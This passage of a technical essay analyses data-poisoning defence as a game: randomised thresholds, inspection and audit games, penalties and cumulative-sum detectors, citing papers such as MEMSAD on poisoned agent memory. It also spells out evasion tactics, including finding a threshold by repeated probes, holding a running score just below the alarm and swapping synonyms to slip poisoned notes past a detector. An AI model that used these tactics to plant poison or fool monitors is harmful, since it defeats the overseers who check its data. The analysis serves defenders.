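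Randomising the threshold also works in the sharp version of the worked example. The best fixed threshold there is 1.86, which costs the company $16,100 a day, made up of $13,000 in damage and $3,100 in audits. Suppose the company instead uses a threshold of 1.5 or 3, each with probability 1/2. Poison just below 1.5 always gets through and does $10,500 of damage a day. Poison just below 3 would do $21,000 but gets through only half the time, so its damage also averages $10,500. Audits of clean batches cost about $3,400, so the total is about $13,900, plus at most $500 for audits of poisoned batches. Randomising saves the company roughly $2,000 a day.

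Ou and Samavi tested their defence on Spambase, a dataset of 4,601 emails, and let the attacker control 20% of the training data. With two radii, the algorithm chose filters that delete 5.8% or 15.7% of the data, with nearly equal probability, and the trained classifier was 85.6% accurate. With three radii, accuracy was 86.1%, and adding more radii made little difference. They report that both results beat every fixed filter they tried.

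This is modest evidence, since the gap between two and three radii is about seven emails in a test set of 1,381. The probabilities also fit the equal-attraction condition poorly. Together, the two solutions would mean that poison does about a third less damage just inside a filter that deletes 16.3% of the data than just inside one that deletes 15.7%. Ou and Samavi acknowledge estimating the damage curve from experiments with fixed filters, and it is probably too rough to give precise probabilities.

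### An equilibrium over thresholds

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, by Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, gives exact formulas for a related game. The defender sees the behaviour of someone who may be an attacker or an ordinary user and decides whether to flag it. The attacker gets a known reward from each possible attack and loses a fixed amount if flagged. The defender gains that same amount from catching an attacker and is penalised for every false alarm. Both sides choose at the same time.

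With n possible behaviours, the defender could choose among 2^n rules for sorting them into flagged and unflagged. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender loses nothing by using only thresholds on the attacker's reward, of which there are at most n + 1. The defender can therefore base the rule on how much the attacker would gain from a behaviour, rather than just how unusual it looks. For a data poisoner, this suggests scoring batches by the damage they could do, where the defender can estimate it.

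In equilibrium, the defender usually draws the threshold at random. Let r₁, r₂ and so on be the possible rewards in rising order, and let d be the attacker's cost of being flagged. Within the range that the defender uses, threshold rᵢ has probability

(rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁) / d.

If the attacker moves up from one reward to the next, the gain is rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁. The chance of being flagged rises by the probability of threshold rᵢ, so the attacker's expected loss rises by that probability times d. The formula sets this added loss equal to the gain, so the attacker has no reason to prefer one level to another.

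The attacker imitates only the ordinary users whose behaviour would be most rewarding to copy. In one numerical example, an attacker can hit a target up to 100 times, gains 1 per hit and loses 120 if flagged. One user in five is an attacker, the defender loses 140 for each false alarm, and ordinary users hit the target 20 times on average. By the formulas, the attacker copies roughly the busiest fifth of ordinary users. The defender gives each threshold from 24 to 100 a probability of 1/120 and flags nobody the remaining 36% of the time. The defender needs the high thresholds, even those like 90 that ordinary users almost never reach, because without them the attacker could make more hits at no extra risk.

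Dritsoula and colleagues assume that the attacker keeps the reward even when caught, like a malicious app that makes money before the store removes it. They say their game model does not fit spam, because a blocked email earns nothing. Poison that an audit finds before training also earns nothing, so their game model fits better when the defender finds the poison after the trained model has been serving users for a while. If detection removes the attacker's gain, the defender needs to equalise reward times survival probability, as in Ou and Samavi's model. Dritsoula and colleagues also assume that the penalty for being caught is the same for every attack and that the game is played once.

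### When random thresholds fail

Randomising the threshold helps only if the attacker cannot learn each threshold in time to use it. In the sharp version of the worked example, an attacker who saw each day's threshold would attack at a strength just below 1.5 on strict days and just below 3 on lenient ones. The average damage would be $15,750, and the company's total cost would be about $19,100, which is $3,000 more than with the best fixed threshold. A company takes this risk if it draws a threshold once a month and leaves it in a configuration file that many people can read.

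Letting attackers retry without penalty does similar harm. If the company draws a threshold of 1.5 or 3 afresh for each submission, an attacker can resubmit the same full-strength batch until it gets through, which takes two tries on average. The company could stop this by drawing only once for each account, but then the attacker would learn from the first rejection which threshold applies. A fixed threshold of 1.86 would reject the same batch every time.

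Random thresholds also make the workload uneven. On days when the threshold is 1.5, the company has nearly seven clean batches to audit, and on the other days almost none. Drawing a separate threshold for each batch gives the same protection with a steadier workload, as long as the attacker can't retry without penalty.

Randomizing the threshold gains little when scores already vary at random. In the original worked example, if the attacker always used strength 1.74, the company's best possible rule would still cost about $9,600 a day, not counting audits of the poisoned batch. An attacker who adapts does at least as much damage, so no rule based on the score, random or not, can save more than about $400 a day compared with a fixed threshold of 2.1.

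### Several detectors at once

Many defenders run several detectors, for example one each for scraped pages, contractors' work and user feedback. The simplest approaches are to give them all the same threshold or to tune each one separately. In 2016, Laszka, Abbas and colleagues, in *Optimal Thresholds for Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied the problem for computer networks, where each machine has its own detector and the attacker chooses which machines to attack. An alarm on any one of them exposes the whole attack. The attacker's expected gain is

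D(A) × (product of the miss probabilities of the machines in A),

where A is the set of machines attacked and D(A) is the damage if nobody notices. The defender sets the thresholds first and pays for false alarms on every machine, attacked or not.

Their smallest example has three machines, *a*, *b* and *c*. Attacking *a* alone does 3 units of damage, *b* alone 5 and *c* alone 6, while any two together do 7. An attacker who has *c* gains only one more unit by adding *a*, and must also get past *a*'s detector. Adding *a* is therefore worthwhile only if its detector misses more than six attacks in seven. The detector on *c* should therefore be the most sensitive and the one on *a* the least. A uniform threshold would cause too many false alarms at *a* or leave *c* exposed.

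Laszka and colleagues prove that a set of thresholds can be optimal only if every machine belongs to at least one of the attacker's best attacks. If a machine belongs to none, the defender can raise its threshold to reduce false alarms without giving the attacker a better attack.

They also prove that finding the attacker's best set of machines is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. This affects the defender too, who needs to know the attacker's best response to evaluate any set of thresholds. A simple shortcut is to add machines one at a time, always choosing the one that raises the attacker's gain most, and stop when no addition would raise it. In theory the result can be arbitrarily bad, but in tests with 2 to 10 sensors and random detector settings, it matched an exhaustive search in at least 94.9% of cases.

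They chose the thresholds by simulated annealing. The program starts with arbitrary thresholds, changes them slightly at random, and keeps the change if it lowers the defender's loss. Early on, it sometimes keeps a change that raises the loss, so that it doesn't get stuck at thresholds that small changes can't improve. With the best uniform threshold, losses were at least 8% higher than with this method in the three-machine example, and at least 18% higher in a model of a water network with 18 sensors. The method also beat separate tuning at every false-alarm cost they tried, though they show that gap only in graphs.

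These gains are larger than any the company in the worked example could get by moving its single threshold. But they depend on the detectors making independent errors, so that two detectors that each miss 20% of attacks together miss only 4%. Detectors for poisoned data may miss the same attacks. Koh and colleagues' attacks, described in the previous section, evaded five anomaly scores at once, so multiplying their miss rates would have greatly overstated the protection.

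### A threshold for an agent's memory

*MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) applies the Stackelberg model to agents that store notes between sessions. Such an agent typically uses an encoder, a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, and retrieves the notes whose numbers are most similar to the user's query's numbers. A poisoned note has no effect unless the agent retrieves it, so the attacker has to make it similar to the intended victims' queries.

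MEMSAD compares each new note with recent queries before the agent stores it, and uses the highest value of this similarity as the anomaly score. It rejects the note if the score is more than κ standard deviations above the average score of a set of clean notes. Gowda sets κ to 2 based on experiments and does not solve the game for the best value.

The main theorem concerns the link between damage and detectability, which the worked example assumes. Since the score is the similarity that retrieval depends on, any small continuous change to a note's numbers that lowers the score also makes the note less likely to be retrieved. Gowda also proves that detection is certain when the poisoned note is more similar to the victim's query than any clean note is, by a large enough margin. The proof requires the victim's query to be in the recent history and not too unusual. The guarantee fails if the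 attacker can also fill the history with misleading queries. The detector that Gowda tested averages the highest similarity with the mean similarity, and for that score the theorem holds only in a weaker form and under a further assumption.

Another result concerns how many clean examples a defender needs to set a threshold, and it applies well beyond agents. With N clean examples and normally distributed scores, the estimated threshold is, with 95% confidence, within

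σ × (1/√N + κ/√(2(N − 1))) × 2.96

of the intended one, where σ is the standard deviation of clean scores. For κ = 2, this is about one standard deviation with 50 examples and half of one with 200. The bound is cautious, and the typical error with 50 examples is about a quarter of a standard deviation. Even so, the company in the worked example could aim for a threshold of 2 and end up with 1.75, which would cost it about $700 a day. That is far more than it could gain by moving from 2 to 2.1.

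The theorem on similarity covers continuous changes, but attackers make discrete ones by editing words. Encoders often give synonyms almost the same numbers, and an attacker can swap words in the hope of lowering the score without hurting retrieval. Gowda reports that four or five swaps per note evaded the detector in 80% to 100% of cases with no loss of retrieval. These figures probably overstate the effect of the swaps. By Gowda's bound, five swaps change the score by at most about 0.02, so they can only help notes that scored barely above the threshold evade detection. Even without swaps, the detector caught only 40% of the notes from one attack, 20% from another and none from the third in the main test. It caught all of the third attack's notes once Gowda calibrated it with queries containing the attacker's code phrase, which a defender would not usually know.

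The main tests used a memory of 1,000 synthetic notes. A combination of defences caught every poisoned note without false alarms, but it relied heavily on a hidden mark that the defender adds to legitimate notes. This defence fails when the agent automatically stores text without marking it.

### An attacker who needs to be accepted

The "game of coding" models decentralised machine learning, in which strangers' computers do calculations for pay. *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) describes a data collector who sends the same calculation to several computers because checking the answer directly would be too expensive. Honest computers return the right answer with a small error of at most Δ, while the attacker's computers can return anything.

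If the highest and lowest answers differ by at most η × Δ, the collector accepts the answers and uses the midpoint between those two. Otherwise, it rejects them all. Two honest answers can differ by at most 2Δ, so the natural threshold is η = 2. As in the worked example, the attacker wants a large error but gains only if the collector accepts. The threshold is public here because, as *Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations* (2026) points out, the acceptance rule is code on a blockchain that anyone can read.

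The collector finds the best threshold in three steps:

1. For each threshold and each probability of acceptance, calculate the largest average squared error that the attacker can cause.
2. Find the combination of error and acceptance that the attacker likes best at each threshold.
3. Choose the threshold at which the attacker's choice is least bad for the collector.

Akbari Nodehi and colleagues give a formula for the first step, which is the hardest. In one of their examples, Δ is 1 and the collector values a result at 25 times the probability of acceptance minus the average squared error.

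| Threshold η | Probability of acceptance | Average squared error | Value to the collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (natural choice) | 37% | 2.10 | 7.2 |
| 6.75 (best committed choice) | 81% | 10.07 | 10.1 |

The best threshold is more than three times the natural one. A lenient rule lets the attacker cause larger errors but also gives them a reason to send answers the collector can accept. Moving the threshold matters much more here than in the worked example because each rejection also discards the honest answers. The result depends heavily on how much the collector values having an answer at all, since the typical error, about 3.2, is more than three times the largest honest one. In another example, with different payoffs for both sides, the best threshold is 3.75.

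Only the highest and lowest answers count, so the attacker gains nothing from controlling more than one computer. Akbari Nodehi and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise*, prove that the attacker also gains nothing by tailoring the false answers to the true one. Acceptance and error depend only on how far the answers are from the truth, so an attacker who ignores the true value can get the same results by drawing errors from the average of the tailored distributions. An earlier paper, *Game of Coding* (2024), notes that real attackers may know the true answer only roughly, so the model if anything overstates their power.

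The results require at least one honest computer, a known limit on honest errors, multiple answers to the same question, and a collector who knows the attacker's payoff, although later papers in the series relax the last condition. Re-labelling can provide multiple answers, since several people can label the same example, but most contributed training data does not. Above all, the attacker must want the collector to accept. An attacker who prefers rejection can send one absurd answer each time, and at any finite threshold the collector will discard every honest answer with it.

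## Random audits and penalties

A threshold never catches an attacker who can score drafts before submitting them. The company can catch such an attacker only by auditing some batches regardless of their scores.

Random audits also show how much poison the score misses, though slowly. If every poisoned batch scored below the threshold, one random audit a day would find poison three or four times a year.

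In the worked example, random audits lose money if all they do is catch poison. They are worth the cost only if the risk of an audit deters people from sending poison. Whether it does depends on what an attacker loses when an audit finds the poison.

### The inspection game

Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. A contributor decides whether to poison a batch, and the company decides whether to audit it. G is the attacker's gain from poison that gets through. F is the penalty, or everything the attacker loses when an audit finds the poison, which can include forfeited pay, future work and legal costs. When the poison is at full strength, G and the company's damage are both $21,000.

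| | Contributor poisons the batch | Contributor sends clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Company audits | Contributor loses F; company pays $1,000 | Contributor gains nothing; company pays $1,000 |
| Company does not audit | Contributor gains G; company loses $21,000 | Nothing happens |

If the company audits with probability a, poisoning brings the attacker an average of

(1 − a) × G − a × F.

The poisoner's expected profit is zero when the audit probability is a = G / (G + F), where G is the gain from undetected poison and F is the penalty if caught. At any higher audit probability, poisoning loses money on average. Weaker poison has a smaller G and needs a lower audit probability, so a rate that deters the strongest poison also deters the rest.

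| Penalty F | Audit probability needed | Audits a day for 100 batches |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | 100 |
| $21,000 | 50% | 50 |
| $189,000 | 10% | 10 |

The company's staff can do six audits a day, so even the largest of these penalties is too small for random audits alone to deter poisoning. With an audit probability of 6%, the penalty would have to be $329,000.

An attacker with a throwaway account has almost nothing to lose. If a new account costs $50, the company would have to audit 99.8% of batches to remove the incentive to poison. Someone who plants comments on public web pages has no account to lose. Audits still catch poison from both kinds of attacker, but only in proportion to the audit rate, so six random audits a day would stop 6% of it.

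### Why higher penalties don't reduce attacks in equilibrium

If any contributor might be an attacker and the company can't commit to an audit rate, the game has no equilibrium in fixed strategies. When the company always audits, nobody poisons the data, so the company would rather stop auditing, and then the attacks start again.

In the mixed equilibrium, each side's probabilities make the other side indifferent. The company audits with probability G / (G + F). Contributors poison with a probability q at which an audit costs exactly as much as the damage it prevents on average:

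q × $21,000 = $1,000, so q = 1/21, or 4.8%.

The attack rate settles at audit cost divided by damage, the same ratio as in the cost rule for thresholds. The penalty F doesn't affect this ratio because the company neither pays nor receives it. Raising F from $21,000 to $189,000 lowers the audit rate from 50% to 10% and leaves the attack rate at 4.8%. The higher penalty discourages attackers at first, but audits then find too little poisoning to be worth their cost, so the company cuts them back until poisoning is as attractive as before.

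The company doesn't save any money either. Its total cost is $1,000 per batch at both penalties, because losses from the poison that gets through cancel out what it saves on audits. The result changes if the company collects the penalty as a fine, F. The attack rate is then $1,000 / ($21,000 + F), or about one batch in 210 for a fine of $189,000.

Commitment makes a much bigger difference. A company that announces an audit rate slightly above 10% and keeps to it removes the motive to attack and pays only about $100 per batch. In the worked example, where one batch in 100 comes from an attacker, a company that can't commit would do no random audits, because even constant attacks would poison fewer than one batch in 21. It would lose $21,000 a day to an attacker who scores drafts. With commitment, a penalty of $189,000 and enough staff, it would pay about $10,000 a day for audits and lose nothing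 to poison.

A commitment to random audits is hard to keep because, once the attacks stop, every audit finds clean data and the audit budget looks like waste. A company that quietly cuts the budget will be safe only until contributors notice.

Contributors may also be able to count audits. von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, studied an inspector with a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer series of periods. The other player sees each inspection, and the game ends if an inspection catches a violation. When one inspection remains for n periods, the equilibrium probability of using it in the current period is

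1 / (n + b),

where b is the penalty divided by the gain from a successful violation.

Suppose the company can audit a daily contributor once in a five-day week, and the penalty equals the gain from poisoning. It should audit with probability 1/6 on the first day. If it hasn't used the audit, the probability rises to 1/5, 1/4 and 1/3 on the following days, and the audit is certain on the fifth. The company has a 2/3 chance of using the audit before the last day, after which the contributor can poison safely. The contributor's expected gain from one full-strength batch is therefore $14,000. A penalty of $189,000 reduces that gain to $6,000 because the company can hold the audit back for longer.

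The inspector's probabilities of inspecting don't depend on how many violations have already succeeded, which helps the company because it doesn't know how much poison it has accepted. If the inspector commits to the same schedule in advance, the other player obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. The company can therefore protect itself by hiding which batches it audits, or by deciding independently whether to audit each batch, so that a quota never runs out.

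### Combining the score with a penalty

A penalty is far more effective when the company also uses the anomaly score. With a threshold t, an attacker who can't score drafts expects to gain

$7,000 × m × Φ(t − m) − F × (1 − Φ(t − m))

from a batch of strength m. The company needs this to be negative at every strength. With a penalty of $21,000, a threshold of 1.56 is enough. It flags 5.9 clean batches on an average day, compared with the 50 audits a day that random selection would need. With a penalty of $189,000, the threshold can rise to 2.58, and the company does one audit every two days. The hardest poison to deter is weak, with a strength of about 0.4 to 0.6, because it hardly raises the score.

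Neither threshold deters attackers who score drafts or those with throwaway accounts. The company could therefore set its threshold with the penalty in mind and use its remaining audits on randomly chosen batches below the threshold. At the higher penalty, this leaves about 5.5 random audits a day, which would deter attackers who score drafts and stand to lose about $360,000 or more.

### When there are more batches than auditors

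Batches differ in how much damage they can do, so the company may want to audit some more often than others. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) studied this problem in *Audit Games*, where a defender can audit one of n targets, such as employees' accesses to hospital records. The defender announces an audit probability for each target and a punishment x. The attacker then picks the target with the highest expected gain, and is punished only if the defender audits that target. The defender loses utility in proportion to x even if nobody attacks, because the threat of harsh punishment creates a fearful workplace.

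For each target, the defender assumes the attacker will choose it. The defender then finds the audit probabilities and punishment that give the best result for the defender while leaving no other target more attractive to the attacker than the assumed one. After doing this for every target, the defender announces the policy with the best result.

If the punishment is fixed, each of the n problems is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The problem is much harder if the defender also chooses the punishment, because the attacker's expected loss is then the product of two variables, the audit probability and the punishment. Blocki and colleagues prove that, apart from some special cases, the best policy either never audits a target or makes it exactly as attractive to the attacker as the one attacked. This narrows the search enough for an algorithm to get as close to the best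 solution as desired in a reasonable time.

The earlier example with two batches and one audit, in which the company lost about $4,667 on average, shows how punishment enters. To deter both attacks, the audit probabilities must be at least

$14,000 / ($14,000 + x) for A and $7,000 / ($7,000 + x) for B.

With only one audit, the probabilities of auditing A and B can't add up to more than 100%. This requires a penalty of about $9,900, with a 59% chance of auditing A and a 41% chance of auditing B.

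A punishment too small to prevent all the damage can be worse than none. Suppose each dollar of threatened punishment costs the company 20 cents because some honest contributors leave. A threat of $5,000 lowers the expected damage only to about $4,300 and costs $1,000, for a total of $5,300. A threat of $9,900 costs about $2,000 and prevents all the damage. A company that tried small punishments first would wrongly conclude that punishment costs more than it saves.

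Real audit teams have several people with different skills. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) extends the model to several inspectors who can each audit only certain targets. For any group of inspectors, the audit probabilities of the targets that only they can check can't add up to more than the number of inspectors in the group. For example, only one person on a company's team might be able to read medical data, and that person might do one of the company's six daily audits. If 20 medical batches arrive each day, their average audit probability can't exceed 5%. Deterring full-strength poison in those batches would take a penalty of $399,000, even if the rest of the team had time to spare. The extended model also allows a different punishment for each target, which could help here.

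### Penalties and honest contributors

The inspection game assumes that audits never condemn clean data. If they condemned one clean batch in 100, ten random audits a day would impose the $189,000 penalty on an honest contributor about every ten days, or $18,900 a day on average. Fifty audits a day with a $21,000 penalty would punish an honest contributor about every other day, but the average penalty would be lower, at $10,500 a day.

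Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, analysed this trade-off for strategic classification, in which people change what they report in order to get a favourable decision, such as a loan. A firm chooses a scoring rule, the probability of checking each kind of claim, and a penalty. Faking a claim doesn't pay when

probability of detection × stakes ≥ rent.

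The stakes are the lost benefit plus the penalty. The rent is what someone saves by faking instead of qualifying honestly, or the whole gain if no honest route is worthwhile. In that second case, if faking also costs nothing, the result is again G / (G + F).

In their running example, an applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake a report of assets at a cost of 0.2, and loses 2 if caught faking. With a 5% chance of detection, faking costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, so the applicant fakes. With a 40% chance, faking costs 1.0 on average, so the applicant earns the credential. A poisoner usually has no honest way to reach the same goal, so a poisoner who is deterred leaves.

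When checks can wrongly flag honest people, the best audit rate in a simple version of the model is the lowest one that deters faking, provided that deterrence justifies the wrongful flags. Checks beyond that rate only harm honest applicants and eventually drive them away. A firm that doesn't bear this harm prefers few checks and the highest permitted penalty, while a planner who counts the harm prefers more checks and a milder penalty.

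They also show that tolerating some faking can be best when people differ in how much they would lose if caught. A single audit rate first deters those with the most to lose, and deterring the rest may cost more than it saves. For the company, those left undeterred would be attackers with throwaway accounts, so some remaining poison doesn't prove that the audit rate is wrong.

An attacker with several routes, such as contractors' work and user feedback, stops only when every profitable route is too risky. Choosing which routes to inspect is NP-hard when the firm has a fixed total number of inspections and attackers have different, overlapping sets of routes. The problem becomes tractable if the firm can buy any number of inspections at a fixed price each, at least when it values only deterrence.

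The model has a single round and assumes that everyone knows the audit policy. It also assumes that the chance of detection depends on which claim a person fakes, not on the size of the lie. That fits a random audit that always finds poison, but not an anomaly score, which rises with the strength of the poison. The evidence is proofs and simulations, without data from real audits.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, model an authority that pays many people according to the type they report and audits some of the reports. They make the more pessimistic assumption that, if several equilibria are possible, people settle on the one that is worst for the authority. In one example, the low type receives 1 and the high type 2, and a low type caught claiming to be high pays a penalty of 4. Lying brings 2 − 4p on average, where p is the chance of an audit, so a low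 type does better by telling the truth when p exceeds 1/4.

At an audit rate of exactly 1/4, low types are indifferent between lying and telling the truth. They may all lie, which leaves the authority with a payoff of 0.25. Just above 1/4, everyone tells the truth and the payoff is close to 1.875. The company should set its audit rate a little above G / (G + F), especially since its estimates of G and F will be rough.

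Das and colleagues also find that a higher penalty allows proportionally fewer audits without changing anyone's behaviour. The authority gains no advantage over a fixed policy by responding to the overall pattern of reports, as long as penalties don't grow faster than payments in percentage terms. But a fixed audit budget can be too small to work. In the example, if the authority can audit at most a quarter of the population, it is an equilibrium for everyone to claim the high type, because the audits are spread too thinly to deter anyone.

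These results assume that the authority keeps the penalty and that the penalty is at least as large as the payment, so that nobody who expects an audit would lie. Both assumptions fail for an attacker who abandons an account and never pays the penalty.

### When attacking itself is costly

An attacker may also have to spend money before attacking. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) includes this cost in a game without penalties. In federated learning, devices train a shared model on their own data and exchange only model updates. Here, vehicles train a model to recognise false safety messages. The attacker takes genuine messages on compromised vehicles and changes their most informative features to extreme values typical of false messages, but keeps the label "benign". The model then learns to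 accept false messages with those values.

The defence combines five measures of suspicion into a score, relabels the most suspicious messages as malicious, and may discard others. Unlike an audit, it doesn't stop every attack. The equilibrium depends on the attacker's and defender's costs and on how much the defence lowers the attack's success rate.

| Cost of attacking | Cost of defending | Equilibrium |
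|---|---|---|
| Above the success rate without defence | Any | No attack and no defence |
| Below the success rate without defence | Above the reduction in success | Attack without defence |
| Below the success rate with defence | Below the reduction in success | Attack despite defence |
| Between the two success rates | Below the reduction in success | Both sides mix |

When both sides randomise, the attack rate equals the cost of defence divided by the amount by which defence reduces the attack's success rate, as in the inspection game. The defence rate equals the difference between the attack's success rate without defence and the cost of attacking, divided by the same reduction.

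In the worked example, an audit always finds the poison. With no penalty, raising the attacker's preparation cost to $2,100 would lower the audit rate needed for deterrence from 100% to 90%. At $21,000, the attacker would give up even without audits. This suggests making accounts harder to obtain when the company can't punish the people behind them.

In Sagduyu and colleagues' formulas, a better defence can turn constant attacks into occasional ones, but it can't enlarge the region with no attack. That region depends only on how well the attack works without any defence. Their conclusion that better defence shifts the game toward no attack is therefore stronger than the formulas support. The costs are also abstract quantities on the same scale as the success rates, so the regions don't show where a real network would fall.

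### How rare checks expose a persistent cheat

An attacker who keeps using the same identity faces a growing risk of being caught, even when checks are rare. *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning* (Gupta and Vaidya, 2019) applies this idea to training split among several worker computers. A central machine sends them data, and they calculate how the model should change. Up to f of them may return false answers.

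The central machine could give every calculation to f + 1 workers, where f is the maximum number of cheats. At least one of these workers is honest, so any false answer causes a disagreement. The machine would then give the calculation to f more workers, and the majority answer would identify the cheats. With three possible cheats, this takes four times as much computing as unchecked training, even when everyone is honest.

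Gupta and Vaidya instead run this check only in randomly chosen rounds. If the machine checks each round with probability c, and a cheat gives false answers with probability r, the chance that the cheat remains unidentified after t rounds is at most

(1 − c × r)^t.

With checks in 5% of rounds, a worker that always cheats has at most a 0.6% chance of going undetected for 100 rounds. A worker that cheats in 10% of rounds has up to a 61% chance of going undetected for 100 rounds, but at most a 0.7% chance over 1,000 rounds. With three workers that might cheat, at least 95% of the calculations on average go into training, compared with 25% when every round is checked.

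Cheating less often delays detection without increasing the total harm. On average, 19 false answers get through before a check catches one, whether the cheat sends them in a row or spreads them over months. If the company audited 6% of batches at random, about 15.7 poisoned batches would get through per account. At full strength, those batches would do $329,000 of damage. The penalty needed to deter an attacker at that audit rate is also $329,000.

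Distributed training can recover from errors like these, because later correct updates still lead the model to a good solution once the cheaters are gone. Poisoned examples, however, stay in the dataset. A company that knows which account sent each batch can remove them after first catching the poisoner. This takes little work if the company hasn't yet trained on them, but if it has, it may have to retrain the model.

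The method requires that fewer than half of the workers be faulty and that workers keep the same identity, because a cheat who could return under a new name after being caught could keep cheating. It also relies on repeating a calculation to find the right answer, which isn't possible for most contributed text.

### Which part of a record to verify

Audits take less work if the auditor checks only part of each record. *Explicit Defense Actions Against Test-Set Attacks* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2017) describes a forecaster who can verify one input and an attacker who knows which one it is and can falsify the others within a fixed limit. The forecaster wants to minimise the largest error the attacker could cause.

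In their small example, a forecaster predicts Friday's and Saturday's stock prices from Wednesday's and Thursday's. Friday's forecast is 1.5 times Thursday's price, minus Wednesday's price, and Saturday's applies the same rule one day later. If the forecaster verifies Wednesday's price, changing Thursday's by 1 moves the forecasts by 1.5 and 1.25, for a total squared error of 3.8. If the forecaster verifies Thursday's price, changing Wednesday's by 1 gives a total squared error of 3.25, so verifying Thursday's is better.

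They repeated the exercise with forecasting models for ten futures markets, using five days of prices to predict the next seven. The best single check lowered the worst-case loss by 78% for the Russian rouble and by more than 97% for silver. In all ten markets, the best day to verify was the latest one, which also had the largest weight in the model.

Among 10,000 randomly generated models, verifying the input with the largest weight was best only 55% of the time, and verifying the latest day was best only 49% of the time. An input with a smaller direct weight can matter more if its errors carry over into later forecasts. For each input, an auditor should work out how much damage an attacker could still do through the others if that input were verified.

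Alfeld and colleagues tested only fixed choices, but random checks would work better in the small example. If the forecaster verified Thursday 54% of the time and Wednesday otherwise, and the attacker couldn't see which day was chosen, the worst expected squared error would fall from 3.25 to about 1.75.

The experiments concern false inputs to a finished model, so their percentages don't carry over to training data. The damage from a false field in training data depends on how the model learns from it, which is harder to calculate than the error of a linear forecast. A company could estimate that damage by corrupting one field at a time in small training runs and measuring how much worse the model becomes.

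## Triggers when data arrive in rounds

Many companies collect data from the same contributors every day, so an attacker can learn from each response. In the sharp version of the worked example, poison of strength m always scores exactly m. An attacker who sees whether the company accepts each batch can find the threshold by trying the middle of the possible range, then the middle of the half that remains, and so on. After five submissions, the attacker knows the threshold to within 0.1.

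*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) describes a similar attack on a classifier that the attacker can use like any other customer. The attacker starts from one sample, submits variations of it, keeps those that the classifier accepts, and combines them into a large set of new attacks. The incoming data then change in a way that depends on the classifier, and the attacker can shape the change to avoid the usual detectors.

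Small doses of poison also accumulate across rounds. Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents for a backdoor, and an attacker who sends one a day can deliver them in just over eight months. A threshold applied to each batch separately takes no account of earlier batches.

### Adding up the evidence

A cumulative-sum test keeps a running total S for each contributor. After every batch, the defender updates it:

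new S = max(0, old S + score − b).

The trigger goes off when the total S exceeds a threshold h, and S then resets to zero. A fixed allowance b is deducted from S each round. Murguia and Ruths (2017), who studied tampering with industrial sensors in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, choose b first. If b is too small, clean data alone eventually push S over any threshold. They then set h to get the false-alarm rate they want. The statistics software company SAS describes the same choice in terms of the average run length, the expected number of samples before an alarm, which should be long for clean data and short after a change.

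Suppose the company in the worked example receives one batch a day from each of 100 regular contributors, and sets b to 0.5 and h to 4. One contributor sends poison of strength 1 every day.

| Day | Score | Running total S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 1.3 | 4.3 (alarm) |

None of these scores reaches 2, so the illustrative threshold would have missed all seven batches.

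With these settings, a clean contributor causes a false alarm about once in 340 batches, or about two a week for the whole company. A threshold on single scores would have to be 2.75 to match that false alarm rate. The next table compares the average number of batches before each test gives an alarm.

| Strength of the poison | Cumulative test | Single-score threshold of 2.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27 | 82 |
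| 1 | 8.4 | 25 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

The cumulative test detects weak poison much faster and the strongest poison slightly slower. A patient attacker with one account would respond by weakening the poison further. If an alarm leads to an audit that closes the account, the attacker's best strength against the cumulative test is about 0.2, which lasts about 100 batches and does $140,000 of damage. Against the single-score threshold of 2.75, the same attacker could do nearly $300,000 of damage.

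Both figures are far above the $49,000 of damage that a patient attacker could do against a threshold of 2, because that threshold is low enough to cause more than two false alarms a day. A cumulative test with as many false alarms would reduce the damage to about $35,000.

### Staying just below the threshold

An attacker who can calculate the scores can avoid the alarm altogether. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) describes the most damaging way, which is to raise the running total exactly to its threshold and hold it there. In the sharp version of the example, the attacker could send one batch of strength 3, one of strength 2, and then batches of strength 0.5 indefinitely. The total would be 2.5 after the first batch and 4 after every later one.

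Over n batches, the poison's combined strength can't exceed 4 + 0.5n without setting off the trigger. The attacker can therefore do up to $28,000 of damage once, plus $3,500 per batch. With a single-score threshold of 2.75, the attacker could do about $19,000 of damage in every batch. The long-run damage therefore depends on the allowance b, while the threshold h affects only the one-off amount. Reducing b would reduce the damage per batch, but the company would have to raise h to avoid more false alarms.

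*Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) explains that an attacker can also alternate between attacks and pauses instead of holding the total steady. For example, two batches of strength 2 raise the total by 3, and six clean batches lower it by 3 on average. The average strength is again 0.5, so pausing doesn't let the attacker exceed the limit on average strength, but it requires less precise control. According to the paper, such attacks work especially well against a defender who tolerates very few false alarms and therefore needs a high threshold.

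Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, worked out how much this tolerance costs. Their attacker knows γ, the average time between false alarms that the defender insists on, and adds a constant drift μ to a randomly fluctuating signal. The defender even knows μ and tunes the test to it. The average time to detection is

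(2/μ²) × (e^(−h) + h − 1),

and the defender chooses h so that the average time between false alarms, (2/μ²) × (e^h − h − 1), equals γ.

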